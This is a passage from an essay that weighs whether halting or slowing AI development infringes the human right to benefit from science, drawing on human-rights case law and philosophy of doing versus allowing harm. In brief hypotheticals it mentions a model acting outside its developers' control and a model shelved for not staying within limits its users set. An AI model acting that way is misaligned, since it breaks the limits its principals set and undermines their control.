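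She still lost, by sixteen votes to one, according to the court's press release, *Banning a woman from donating embryos obtained from in vitro fertilisation* (2015). Italy had argued that the ban protected the embryo's potential for life. The court accepted that this aim could be linked to protecting morals and the rights of others, without deciding whether an embryo counts as one of the "others". It gave Italy a "wide margin of appreciation", meaning broad freedom to decide for itself, because the question was so sensitive, according to legalblog.ie's *Surrogacy [ECHR]*.

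The second Italian case is the closest to the argument against slowing AI. The Committee itself decided it, though the Committee is not a court and its decisions on individual complaints end in recommendations. The complainants were a couple, S.C. and G.P. The woman carried a hereditary disorder that causes painful bone deformities. Of the ten embryos from their second IVF cycle, nine either had the disorder or could not be tested, and the couple wanted to donate those nine to research. They argued that Italy's ban on such research slowed the search for a cure and so violated their right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress.

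The Committee refused to consider this claim on its merits in its decision on the complaint, *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2019), because the couple had not shown that they were actual or potential victims. Their petition described in detail what embryo research might do for diseases such as Alzheimer's, but it gave no evidence that donating these nine embryos would help anyone with the woman's disorder, or even that scientists would use them to study it. The Committee called the benefit to the couple "speculative". It added that the claim would have been admissible if they had shown a "probable, or at least a reasonable, link" between the donation and better treatment for themselves.

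The couple also said that the ban violated their right to take part in science and the freedom of research. Both arguments failed because the couple had not shown that handing over an embryo is a way of taking part in research, and they had never planned to do any research themselves. A stem-cell biologist whose research the same law prevented might have had a stronger case.

The couple lost their claim about a future cure, but they won a claim about an existing treatment in the same decision on the same statute. One of their ten embryos was free of the disorder but had a low chance of implanting. S.C. did not want it transferred into her uterus, but she gave in after the clinic threatened to sue her, and she later miscarried. The Committee held that the transfer was a forced medical intervention that violated her right to health. It also found that both partners' right to health had been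 violated, because the fear of another forced transfer kept them from using IVF, which was otherwise available in Italy.

### Four features of the cases

Four factors in each claim explain the outcomes fairly well: whether the technology existed, whether anyone had shown that it worked, whether the people missing out could be identified, and whether access endangered others.

| Claim | Did it exist? | Shown to work? | Identifiable claimants? | Danger to others? | Result |
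|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevirapine, South Africa, 2002 | Yes | Yes, enough for the government to choose it | Yes, as a group | None at issue | Won |
| Experimental drugs, United States, 2007 | Yes | No | Yes | None at issue; the patients bore the risk | Lost |
| IVF, Costa Rica, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only to embryos, which the court did not count as persons | Won |
| Embryo donation, Italy, 2015 | The embryos did, the cures did not | No | Yes, as donor | To embryos, whose status the court left open | Lost |
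| Embryo donation, Italy, 2019 | The embryos did, the cure did not | No | Not shown to be victims | Not reached | Inadmissible |
| IVF without forced transfer, Italy, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not weighed | Won |

Every successful claim was to a technology that existed and worked. The American patients lost even though the drugs they wanted existed and were already in trials.

A claim can succeed without naming the people it would help. The associations in South Africa sued on behalf of unnamed women, many of them not yet pregnant, but a doctor could recognise such a woman when she came to the clinic and say what she needed. The couple in the 2019 case were known by name, but their claim failed because they could not show a connection between themselves and the benefit.

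These cases are a weaker guide to how courts treat danger to others, because the only possible third parties were embryos. The Inter-American judges decided an embryo's legal status, examined how much the ban protected it, and ruled against the state. The European judges left that status open and let Italy decide. The courts differed on whether embryos counted as third parties, so their rulings don't support a general rule about danger to others.

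### Where a claim against slowing AI would fall

A claim against slowing AI can resemble any of these cases, depending on what the government does. Suppose it orders hospitals to switch off a mammogram-reading program that their own trials have shown to catch cancers early. The patients would be in roughly the same position as the South African mothers. If the government wanted to study the program for another two years, they could answer that research did not justify withholding nevirapine in the South African case. Most proposals to slow AI leave existing tools alone, so few patients would have this claim.

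Suppose a company has finished a new general-purpose model and a regulator will not let it be released. Nobody has shown that the model is safe or that it cures anything. This is close to the American case, but the patient's claim is weaker in one respect. The dying patients in that case asked to risk their own lives. Here, the regulator may fear that the model will help someone build a weapon or will act outside its developers' control, which would endanger people who never agreed to the risk. A court that would not let patients risk their own lives is unlikely to grant them access that also endangers others.

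A halt on training gives the patient her weakest claim. She would be arguing, as S.C. and G.P. did, that the state is slowing the search for her cure. The Committee would hear the claim only if she showed a reasonable link between the forbidden training run and a treatment for herself. She might have one if the halt stopped a laboratory from training a model to design a drug for her own rare disease, and she had a place in a planned clinical trial of that drug. The link is much less direct with a general model, because someone has to use the model to find a drug, the drug has to pass its trials, and a regulator has to approve it while she is still alive. If the Committee accepted the link, the government could still try to justify the halt under Article 4.

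A machine-learning researcher would be a better claimant, because he can say that the state stopped him from doing work he had planned. But his complaint would be about his own freedom, and its success would not depend on whether his work ever cured anyone.

The Costa Rican case gives opponents of a slowdown their best argument about danger to others. The ban there failed partly because it did little to protect embryos, which were also being lost in ways the state allowed. Similarly, if one country stopped training large models while its rivals continued, its citizens would lose the benefits and might still face nearly the same danger. A government acting alone would need to answer this objection. The objection would be easier to answer under a treaty that bound all the leading countries, since the halt would then remove more of the danger.

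In reply, the government could cite the latitude that European judges gave Italy. It could argue that if a state may restrict research to protect embryos, whose moral status is disputed, it can surely do so to protect living people. This is persuasive about whose interests a state may protect, but the dispute over AI is mostly about how likely the harm is. The judges deferred to Italy on a moral question that divides societies, and they might well examine a prediction of harm more closely.

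These precedents also do not cover many slowdowns. All five complaints were against states or their officials, so none would help a patient who objected to a company's own pause. A patient also could not complain to the Committee about an American or Chinese law, because the United States has not joined the Covenant and China has not accepted the complaints procedure.

### Why courts may be the wrong place to look

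Someone who believes that slowing AI wrongs the sick can reply that all this shows very little. A court needs a particular person with an injury, evidence that the defendant caused it, and a remedy it can order. Claims about future technologies rarely have any of these, however much good the technologies would do. Suppose a government cancels a vaccine two years before it would have been ready. No individual can prove that she would have caught the disease and that the vaccine would have saved her, so perhaps nobody can sue. Thousands may still die because of the cancellation, and most of us would think the government bore serious blame.

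The decisions support this reply. The Committee dismissed S.C. and G.P.'s complaint about research without ruling on whether Italy's ban was compatible with Article 15, saying that it could not assess a law in the abstract. Three years earlier, Italy's Constitutional Court had heard the couple's challenge to the same ban and recognised a conflict between the rights of the embryo and the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. It left the moral question open, holding that the legislature should resolve the conflict because the question divides lawyers, scientists and society.

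The reply is convincing about two of the four features, that the cure does not exist yet and that nobody can name the person it would save. These may matter far more to a court than they should to a legislator deciding whether to delay the cure. But anyone weighing the moral claim also has to consider the other two, how likely the technology is to work and whom it might harm. The dying American patients lost on the question of how likely the technology was to work.

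If courts are badly placed to judge claims about future technology, as the reply assumes, their silence is no evidence against the moral claim, but their decisions in favour of patients also provide little evidence for it. Those decisions gave the mothers in South Africa and the couples in Costa Rica access to treatments that doctors could have provided the same week.

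## Does slowing AI take something from people, or only fail to give it?

People who say slowing AI infringes the right to science may mean that the benefits are already on their way and nobody may obstruct them. On this negative reading, a government ban is interference. Or they may mean that somebody has to provide the benefits. On this positive reading, a government owes its people gradual progress towards them, within its resources, and a ban is at worst a step backwards that other steps might make up for.

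The difference between obstructing benefits and failing to provide them matters when a government does some good along with the harm. Suppose a health ministry blocks an AI project for two years and, in the same budget, doubles its grants for malaria research. The ministry can cite the grants in its defence if its duty is to provide benefits, and patients as a whole may even be better off. But the grants don't excuse breaching a duty not to obstruct, just as a man who steals his neighbour's insulin can't make up for it by donating to a hospital.

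Both readings have support in General Comment 25. In paragraph 15, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that the right contains freedoms and entitlements, which give states negative as well as positive obligations. Under paragraph 42, states must not interfere "directly or indirectly" in people's enjoyment of the right. Examples include barriers to scientific careers, arbitrary limits on internet access, and unjustified obstacles to collaboration between scientists in different countries. In each of these cases, the state blocks something people could otherwise do or get for themselves, and none of them concerns a product that has yet to be made.

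Paragraphs 45 to 47 set out the positive duties. States must fund research and education, and use the maximum of their available resources to overcome the hurdles that keep people from benefiting from new technologies. Applications should be affordable "as far as possible" to those who need them. Because the Committee includes the advancement of science here, a complaint that a cure will come late fits most easily under the duties that states may meet gradually. The division between kinds of duty isn't strict, though, since the same paragraphs also include a duty to protect scientific freedom.

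Opponents of restriction have good reasons to prefer the negative reading. It requires no government spending, and it avoids the hard question of who would have to provide everyone with the benefits of AI. It also leaves a state less room to argue that it can comply gradually. The main advantage is that negative duties are stricter, so a government would need a much better reason to breach them.

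### Why negative duties are stricter

Philippa Foot's 1967 article on abortion began the modern debate about doing and allowing harm. In a later passage, quoted in Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (2012), Foot says we think it is worse to murder someone for the price of a winter coat than to keep back money meant for Oxfam, even though somebody may die either way.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to treat failing to give people something as less bad than taking it from them. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels argues that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. His best-known argument compares two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones finds his cousin unconscious under the water and lets him drown, yet he seems no better than Smith.

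The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives Warren Quinn's answer that a stricter duty is harder to override, but not always worse to break without justification. Your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep a stranger out. Yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a stranger's. Similarly, a minister who lets patients die out of spite can't excuse herself by saying she only failed to help.

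An opponent of slowing AI could side with Rachels and stop caring whether a ban is interference. But she would then have to condemn a government that never funded medical AI as severely as one that banned it, if the same number of patients died. That would be odd for someone who mainly wants governments not to interfere.

Quinn also explained why negative duties are strict. He argued that if other people could injure or kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, the man's body would belong to the community rather than to him. Woollard, in *If This Is My Body*, defends the distinction on similar grounds. She argues that a thing belongs to a person only if that person has special authority over it, and that the person needs both to be protected from other people's actions and to keep that authority.

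This explanation is awkward for opponents of a halt on AI training. It shows why nobody may cut Ana open to save five strangers, but not why nobody may stop a company from inventing a drug that Ana would have bought. Neither the company nor the drug belongs to her, and it is her disease that kills her. The company is in a better position to use this explanation to object to a halt, because it owns the computers.

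### Between killing and letting die

Killing and letting die are easy to tell apart in simple cases. In one of Woollard's examples, a rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital when he sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. He may drive on, because the other two would die if he stopped. But if the boulder is instead blocking the road, he may not push it onto the trapped man to clear the way. In Foot's terms, pushing the boulder starts a harmful sequence of events, while driving on allows one he didn't start to continue.

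Preventing a rescue is harder to classify as doing or allowing harm. The person who prevents it acts, as a killer does, but the victim dies of something that was already under way. Foot called this "enabling" when the person removes an obstacle to the harm, and she counted it as a way of allowing harm. Quinn counted it as doing harm, because he held that you do harm if your most direct contribution to it is an action, and removing an obstacle is an action.

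In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), which became the standard treatment of the problem, Jeff McMahan argued that neither answer fits every case. A man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter has put a net beneath him. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves his own net to catch two other people, he merely lets the man die. In another case, a man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save a starving village. McMahan judged that if the man phones to stop the payment, he too merely allows harm.

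According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan concluded that someone who removes a protection merely allows harm if he provided the protection himself and it either needs more from him to keep working or has not started working yet. If either condition isn't met, he does harm.

Samuel Rickless, who agrees with Foot, replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. He thinks the enemy also merely allows the death, though for a wicked reason. Woollard responds with a case in which the motive is love whoever owns the net. A man takes the net from under a jumper to save his wife from a nearby fire. He does harm if the net belongs to the jumper, but if it is his own, he is refusing to let someone else use it.

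Woollard made ownership part of the theory in her 2015 book, *Doing and Allowing Harm*. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, illustrates this with a car rolling towards a cliff and a rock that would stop it. Someone who moves the rock usually just allows the driver's death. But he does harm if the rock belongs to the driver, if it belongs to a third person who has legitimately authorised its use to protect the driver, or if the driver has a claim to it based on something other than need.

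A case in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Woollard's *Doing and Allowing Harm* suggests that ownership isn't all that matters. Paul is trapped in a cave on Mars and has run out of oxygen, but the cave happens to hold a pocket of breathable air that only Peter, his enemy, knows about. Peter sucks the air out, and Paul dies. The reviewer uses the case against a different part of Woollard's theory, but it is relevant here because Peter seems to kill Paul even though Paul doesn't seem to own the air. So it may be possible to harm someone by removing a thing he neither owns nor knows about, provided it is there and would have saved him.

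Other philosophers put these cases in a third category, separate from killing and letting die. Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing someone's rescue is a way of doing harm but is, other things being equal, no worse than letting him die. It is worse if the thing he needed didn't belong to the person who kept it from him. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland rank the third category between the other two. They argue that you must sacrifice more to avoid removing someone's protection than to avoid letting him come to harm, and more still to avoid harming him directly.

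### Banning a tool that works

Suppose a state bans a program that private hospitals have bought and use every night to read brain scans for signs of a stroke. The state does harm on McMahan's test because it did not provide the program, and on Woollard's because the program belongs to the hospitals, which use it to protect their patients. For Hanser, the state prevents rescues by taking away something that isn't its own, which is the worse way to prevent them. Foot and Rickless would still call this allowing harm, but on most views "taking" is a fair word for what the state does.

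McMahan's and Woollard's tests lead to different answers if the state runs the hospitals and pays for the program itself. On McMahan's test, a ministry that cancels the program merely withdraws its own aid, because the state provided the program and has to pay for it again every year. On Woollard's test, the ministry may still do harm, because the patients may have a claim based on more than need. For instance, they may have paid health contributions for thirty years, or a statute may entitle them to the scan. Woollard's test seems better here, because a public hospital is not doing people a favour when it treats them after they have paid for its services.

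The Covenant also protects these patients. Its presumption against retrogressive measures covers programmes the state itself set up, so a government can't avoid it by saying that it only took back what it gave.

### Halting the training of a model

Now suppose the state forbids a company to train a general-purpose model that might, some years later, help chemists find a cure for Ana's illness. The state has blocked work that might have led to a cure, but it has not taken an existing cure away from her.

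The state has done more than fail to give Ana something. The engineers, the money and the computers are the company's, and sending inspectors to its data centre goes further than declining to build a state model. Similarly, a man on a beach who holds back a swimmer heading for a drowning child has done more than fail to swim out himself.

"Taking" doesn't fit either, because the cure doesn't belong to Ana and the company hasn't committed it to her or anyone else. If the company had already agreed with her hospital to use the model on her disease, her position would be more like that of the man with the net. Without such an agreement, "blocking" is the most accurate word, but the state blocks a rescue only if someone was attempting one, as the swimmer was when he headed for the child. The company may have been hoping to sell a better coding assistant instead.

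Ana gets her cure only if the training, the drug search, the trials, the approval and the delivery all succeed in time. If, for illustration, each of these five steps had an even chance, her chance of a cure would be about 3 in 100. If a cure was coming, the halt blocked it, however unlikely the cure had been, just as a poisoner whose dose might have failed is still a killer if it works. If no cure was coming, the halt took nothing from her. Nobody will ever know which was the case, so she can complain that the state put her at risk of a blocked rescue. Her complaint is real, but smaller than that of a stroke patient whose hospital has just lost its program.

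Quinn's view gives the most support to calling the halt an act of killing, because passing a law is an action. But by the same rule, the man who phones his accountant is a killer, which hardly anyone believes. Quinn acknowledged that his account might need "special amendments" for cases where someone withdraws aid.

Hanser's view is less helpful to opponents of the halt. He accepts that preventing a rescue infringes a negative right of the victim, but he thinks it is about as serious as letting the victim die. If he is right, opponents can prove that the halt is interference and still not get the strictness they wanted from the negative reading. They could reply that the halt is one of the worse cases, because the state is blocking the rescue with resources that aren't its own. That is fair, but it makes their complaint only somewhat stronger than a complaint about letting die, and far weaker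 than Andreessen's charge of a "form of murder".

It also matters whether the companies themselves want to slow down. McMahan allows that one person can withdraw aid on another's behalf, as when a second firefighter moves the first one's net to where more people need it. Some developers have asked for government limits, and Amodei wants Congress to set a waiting period. If every company wanted a halt but none dared to stop alone, a state that enforced one would be helping them withdraw their own aid, which is much closer to not giving. This argument would not apply to a company that wanted to continue.

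All of this assumes that how a death comes about matters a good deal. McMahan himself had doubts about that by the end of his article. He imagined a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die, and asked whether how someone acts "on that single occasion" could credibly matter more than all the extra life that would be lost. If his doubt is justified, the number of people who live or die because of a halt matters more than whether the halt takes a benefit from them, blocks it or fails to give it.

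### When a company stops its own project

When Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, it withheld its own work. The model wasn't helping anyone yet, and finishing it would have taken more of the company's money and effort. The delay therefore counts as failing to give on both McMahan's test and Woollard's, as does the man's call to his accountant. This is so even though people had come to expect a new model every few months. In an example of Quinn's, a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. The man has let his neighbour die rather than killed him, even though he usually refuels the furnace.

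Failing to give people something can still be wrong. Woollard thinks we must save a drowning child even if it requires a significant sacrifice, and that we owe regular, smaller contributions to people in lasting need. A company that kept a finished cure on its servers because releasing it would be a nuisance would be doing something terrible. But it would be failing in a positive duty, and it could defend itself with reasons that would never excuse a theft, such as the burden on itself.

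Some things a company does with its own technology are different. If a hospital has paid for five years of a diagnostic service and the company switches it off in the second year, "taking" is again the right word, because the hospital has a claim to the service that doesn't depend on need. If a company buys the only rival working on a drug-finding model and shuts the project down, it has blocked someone else's work much as a state would. If a company pauses because a minister has privately threatened it, Ana's complaint is against the minister.

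### Can anyone take away what does not exist?

Most complaints about halted research face the same objection. Ana's cure, for example, doesn't exist, so nobody can have taken it from her or kept it from reaching her.

The objection that slowing AI takes nothing from people because they don't yet have its benefits is too broad as it stands. A man who salts a farmer's field in March takes the August harvest from him, even though the crop hasn't grown yet. The objection also makes the timing of a ban matter too much. A ministry that bans a diagnostic program the day after hospitals start using it deprives their patients of something. If it banned the program a day before they started, the patients would lose the same scans and the same years of life, so the ministry should not escape blame.

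But unlike the farmer, who owns the field, Ana doesn't own the laboratory. So the objector can improve the objection by arguing that nobody can take from Ana something she has no claim to.

The usual reply to the claim that slowing AI only fails to give people something is an analogy with a blocked vaccine trial. Suppose a laboratory has a promising malaria vaccine, volunteers for a trial and private money to pay for it. A minister forbids the trial because she dislikes the laboratory's director. Nobody yet knows whether the vaccine works, and the children who will catch malaria don't own it. Most of us would still say she has wronged the children as well as the director.

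It is less clear that she wrongs the children by *interfering*. A second minister might scrap public funding for an identical trial on a whim, with the same number of deaths. The scientists and donors in the private trial have an extra complaint, because the first minister stopped them from using what was theirs. But for the children, there seems to be little difference between the two ministers. The example shows that withholding a benefit that doesn't exist yet can be a serious wrong, but it gives much less support to the idea that children have a strict negative right to the results of other people's research.

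The answer also depends on how close the vaccine is to existing. If the minister had instead closed a department where somebody might eventually have thought of a vaccine, the children's complaint would be much weaker, though no vaccine exists in either case. The Committee made a similar distinction when it asked S.C. and G.P. for a reasonable link between donating their embryos and a treatment for themselves, but did not require that the treatment already exist.

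Most halts on frontier training are more like closing the department than forbidding the trial. The vaccine trial has a disease, a candidate drug and volunteers, while a general-purpose model has none of these when its training begins. But a halt could also catch a laboratory training a model solely to design malaria vaccines, with a factory and a trial site ready. The people waiting for that vaccine could then object on nearly all the same grounds as the children in the example.

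## Who would owe people the benefits of AI?

Governments that have joined the Covenant owe their own people some access to the benefits of science. Hardly anyone else has such a definite duty. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, has not joined, and no treaty obliges a company to invent a medicine or release a model. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some think a right exists only if we can say who must honour it, a condition known as claimability. Others think people can have a right before anyone has worked out who must honour it.

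### The United States and China

The United States signed the United Nations Covenant in October 1977 but has never ratified it. The Covenant had 171 parties in October 2020, according to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law (2021), which noted that the United States is bound only by the sister treaty, on civil and political rights. According to *China Ratification History*, a table of human rights treaties, China ratified the Covenant in March 2001, and it took effect there three months later. The table also shows that China signed the sister treaty in 1998, but lists no ratification.

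So each country has accepted the treaty that the other has not. The sister treaty contains the right to life, the obvious legal basis for a complaint that AI endangers people. On paper, an American can cite a treaty right against that danger but not one to AI's benefits, and a Chinese citizen can do the reverse. The division is less neat in practice, because the Covenant's right to health can also support safety, and patients in some countries have used the right to life to demand medicines.

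Congress could halt all frontier training without breaking any duty under Article 15, because the United States has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. Signing means only that a state should not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. A halt on the largest models that let universities and hospitals continue their research would fall far short of that. A halt in China would have to pass the Article 4 test, though the Committee could probably raise the halt only when reviewing one of China's periodic reports. The same test would apply to a halt in Britain, which joined the Covenant in 1976 and where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. If the United States and China agreed on the "verified slowdown" that the AI Futures Project wants, only China would have to justify it under the Covenant.

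Customary law might still bind the United States. A rule becomes custom only if states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. Many of the commentators whom Yu cites believe that the whole Universal Declaration has become custom. If they are right, Article 27 binds the United States too.

This argument is much stronger for some articles of the Declaration than for others. The American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of foreign relations law lists the human rights violations that, in the Institute's view, customary law forbids. The list includes genocide, slavery and torture, but nothing about science. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the US Supreme Court said that the Declaration does not of its own force impose obligations under international law. States also show little sign of feeling bound by the right to science in particular. In paragraph 2 of the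 United Nations comment, the Committee complains that science is among the areas of the Covenant that get the least attention in states' reports, and those states have ratified the Covenant.

Even if Article 27 were customary international law, its content would depend on what states do. Since 1948, states have licensed drugs, restricted nuclear technology and banned human cloning, mostly without anyone accusing them of breaching the article. A customary right to science might forbid a government to exclude one ethnic group from a vaccination programme, but it probably could not forbid a general delay imposed for safety.

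### People in other countries

Suppose Britain halts frontier training, which stops a London laboratory from training a model that would have benefited a woman in Nairobi. Kenya has joined the Covenant and owes her whatever Article 15 requires. But Britain imposed the halt, so her complaint is against the British government, which has no authority over her.

The Committee gives her some support. It says in paragraph 83 that states have obligations beyond their borders and that their international agreements should help developing countries build the capacity to produce scientific knowledge and benefit from it. Under paragraph 84, states must regulate the multinational companies they can control to ensure those companies respect the right abroad as well as at home, and must give their victims a remedy. None of this obliges Britain to let a company train a model because Kenyans might gain from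 it. The Committee also says states should share benefits with developing countries, but this concerns how they distribute benefits that already exist.

In *International cooperation under the human right to science*, Besson finds the Committee's examples misleading. On her account, a state owes human rights duties to the people over whom it has jurisdiction, usually those on its territory and occasionally people abroad whom it effectively controls. A duty to stop a British company from causing harm in Kenya depends instead on Britain's control over the company. Since Britain has no control over the woman in Nairobi, it does not owe her the duties it owes a patient in Leeds. It may have a "responsibility" for her right, Besson's term for something a state owes to other states rather than to the person who would benefit.

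Achermann and Besson (2023), in *International cooperation under the human right to science*, point out that after announcing a duty to cooperate, the Committee mostly says in this part of the comment what states "should" do, which leaves it unclear how much of this is binding. They also criticise it for saying little about how states are to divide the work, beyond separating developed from developing countries. Besson lists other grounds for allocating duties, such as capacity, need, proximity and having caused the problem. For AI, allocating by capacity would put most of the burden on the United States and China, whereas allocating by proximity would put it on the woman's own government, which has no frontier laboratory.

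Besson's solution is to treat the duties as collective. Science and its dangers cross borders, so no state can secure the right for its people on its own. States must cooperate to decide who does what, preferably through international institutions. Opponents of slowing AI could use this to demand that a halt in London take Kenyan patients into account. But Besson thinks the right also protects people against dangerous research done elsewhere, so the same collective duty could require states to negotiate a slowdown. She notes with disapproval that some scientists, investors and governments already read the right as an individual right to innovation, even at the expense of other human rights.

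### What companies owe

The main international standard for companies is the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. It is not a treaty. Under it, companies should respect human rights, meaning they should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm they are involved in. These rights include those in the Covenant, so a company has a responsibility to respect the right to science whether or not its home state has ratified the Covenant.

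The Principles don't require companies to invent anything. A company may choose to promote human rights as well as respect them, but doing so doesn't make up for abuses. The UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the Principles says that a company has an adverse impact when its own action removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy a right. A company might do that by lobbying to keep a rival's diagnostic program out of hospitals, but it doesn't do that by never building such a program itself. Otherwise, companies in unrelated industries would be infringing the right to science simply because they hadn't built one.

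As Achermann and Besson note, the Committee does not explain in its comment how the duty to cooperate could bind businesses. It asks governments to regulate them. Besson holds that private bodies have responsibilities for the right to benefit from scientific progress, but they don't owe these to any particular patient, and someone still has to divide up the responsibilities.

A company can owe people more because of what it has promised. A hospital with a contract, for example, can insist on the service it bought. OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a far broader promise, that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A patient who took this literally could claim the cure as a member of humanity. However, the for-profit company is now a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit, but they owe no duty to any person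 because of that person's interest in the benefit. The charter also commits OpenAI to making AI safe, so even as a moral promise it supports delay as much as release.

### Rights without anyone to claim them from

The moral argument against slowing AI doesn't depend on treaties, so its defenders could accept everything above and say the law hasn't caught up with morality. People might have a right to AI's benefits even though no document specifies who must provide them. There is an old dispute about whether any human right can exist without a specified provider.

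Joel Feinberg argued in *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970) that a right is ordinarily a valid claim against someone, and that rights matter because they let people demand things as their due instead of hoping for kindness. Yet declarations of human rights promise food and medicine to people in countries too poor to supply them. Feinberg said that these documents use "right" in a special "manifesto" sense, which need not match anyone's duty. He thought that a person in serious need has a kind of claim against the world, even if it is against no one in particular. He called such claims "permanent possibilities of rights" and sympathized with people who spoke of them as rights already, since that is a forceful way of telling governments what to aim at.

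Ana's claim to an AI-discovered cure fits the idea of a manifesto right well. Her illness gives everyone a reason to want the cure found, and gives her government a reason to set up institutions that might find it. But a manifesto right can't support an accusation. If Ana has a claim only against the world, she can't say that a particular engineer has violated it by working less.

In *The Dark Side of Human Rights* (2005), Onora O'Neill argues that if nobody can say who has to do what for whom, a supposed right to goods or services is only an aspiration. This objection doesn't apply to rights to liberty. Everyone must refrain from torturing Ana, and anyone who does torture her has wronged her, with or without institutions. But if she goes without medicine, nobody can tell who has wronged her until an institution has given somebody the job of supplying it.

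One answer is that the Covenant gives this duty to states. O'Neill replies that duties which come from a treaty bind only the states that joined it, so the matching rights are no longer ones that people have simply as human beings. The United States has not joined, so a person in Detroit has different rights to the benefits of science from a person with the same disease across the river in Canada. O'Neill also points out that states have promised only to take steps towards arrangements under which people will get the goods, not to supply the goods themselves. Others have to do most of the supplying, and with AI these are researchers who have made no promise at all.

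Amartya Sen replies to objections of this kind in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004). He uses Kant's distinction between perfect obligations, which specify exactly who must do what, and imperfect ones, which leave that open. His example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which neighbours reportedly witnessed without helping. (Later reporting found that far fewer people saw the attack than newspapers had claimed, but the example works as an imagined case.) The killer breached a perfect obligation, while the neighbours breached an imperfect one to consider seriously what help they could reasonably give. No rule determined which neighbour should have phoned the police, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them had to.

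If Sen is right, people who can build useful AI have an obligation to consider seriously what it could do for the sick. This obligation is real, but much weaker than a duty to build. The neighbours knew that a particular woman was in danger and that a phone call might save her, whereas an AI company knows only that a new model might help other people save someone. Sen also says that a freedom can be the basis of a human right only if it is important and society can do something to secure it. Tranquillity fails the second condition because, although it may matter greatly to a person, it is too hard for others to guarantee. Basic medical care meets both conditions. A cure that no one knows how to find may not, though a serious effort to look for one might.

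Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) argues that every basic right involves three duties rather than one: to avoid depriving people of the thing, to protect them from others who would deprive them, and to aid those who have been deprived. Even the right to physical security requires police and courts as well as individual restraint. The later division of duties into respecting, protecting and fulfilling a right draws heavily on Shue's account.

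In one of Shue's examples, a landowner who has always grown beans that his village eats signs a contract to grow flowers for export instead. The price of beans rises, and a poor family's children go hungry. Shue's main point is that the village had no institution to protect people from a foreseeable result of an ordinary contract. Applied to AI, his approach divides the duties among several parties. The company must not deprive people of treatment they have, the government must protect them, and those with the means must help people who go without. On this view, people could have a right to AI's benefits without having a right that any particular company keep going. Because the family already depended on the beans, an AI company that withdraws a program clinics have come to depend on is more like the landowner than one that declines to build the next version.

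John Tasioulas gives the most direct answer to O'Neill. In *The Moral Reality of Human Rights* (2007), he argues that a right exists when a person's interest is weighty enough to impose duties on others, and that we can know this before we know who those others are. If a child is in trouble off a beach where fifty strong swimmers are sunbathing, the child has a right to rescue even before the swimmers agree on who will go. If none of them goes, the fact that nobody had been chosen doesn't excuse them.

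This is probably the best argument for a moral right to AI's benefits. It shows that a right can exist before anyone has allocated the duties, but not that this particular right exists. Tasioulas himself asks whether people could carry out the duties and how heavy the burden would be. Swimming fifty metres is a light burden for a strong swimmer, but a duty to invent would require particular people to spend years on work they had not chosen. That is uncomfortably close to the conscription of scientists that worried the drafters of Article 27. A duty to fund research by willing people is much easier to justify.

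### A company shelves a model

Suppose a company plans to release a general-purpose model, then shelves it because the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set in internal tests. Does anyone have a right to have the company release it?

A customer whose contract promised that model by a certain date has a legal claim against the company for as long as the contract provides. An ordinary subscriber pays for a service and has no claim to a particular future model. Patients have no legal claim either. Under the Guiding Principles, the company should not reduce people's enjoyment of their rights, and the decision leaves everyone with the tools they already had.

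The moral theories mostly agree with the law here, even those most open to rights that no one in particular has a duty to fulfill. On Sen's view, the company owes the sick serious consideration. It can give them that and still hold back a model because it acts outside its instructions. But it may also owe some thought to narrower uses, such as letting a medical laboratory run the model under supervision, and a patient could fairly ask whether it had considered such uses. On Tasioulas's view, the patient may have a right that somebody advance medicine, but if other companies have roughly similar models, this company isn't the only one that could do so. It also has reason to fear that releasing its model would harm other people.

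The Committee tells states to use compulsory licences where necessary. These let other manufacturers make a patented medicine without the owner's consent, and they are the nearest thing in the United Nations comment to forcing an unwilling company to share. But such a licence covers an existing medicine whose patent has made the invention public, and it doesn't order the owner to make or sell anything. It is therefore poorly suited to making the company release a model that failed its safety tests.

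The right to science also gives some protection to people who stop work on a project. Paragraph 13 of the comment includes in scientific freedom the freedom to question the ethical value of a project and to withdraw from it on grounds of conscience. An engineer who refuses to finish a model because she thinks it is dangerous is exercising this freedom. It would be strange if the same article gave patients a right to make her continue.

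The answer would change if the company were withholding a finished cure that nobody else could make. The danger would then be known, only the company could help, and helping would be easy, so it could hardly say that the duty might belong to someone else.

### When the developer is willing

Now suppose that the company wants to release the model and a government passes a law forbidding it. The duty not to obstruct would clearly fall on that government, which could meet it by repealing the law.

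O'Neill's objection has little force here, since she accepts that duties not to interfere don't need to be assigned to particular people or institutions. The government can also wrong patients by blocking a model that nobody owed them. Ana's neighbour has no duty to cook for her while she is ill, but if he sets out with a pot of soup and a stranger blocks the stairs out of spite, the stranger wrongs Ana as well as the neighbour. So a critic can consistently say that a company may withhold its model and that the state must not stop the company from offering it.

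This establishes who has to answer the complaint, but not how good it is. The soup was on its way to Ana, while a general-purpose model may never lead to anything she needs. The stranger would also have an excellent defence if the pot were leaking gas into a stairwell full of people.

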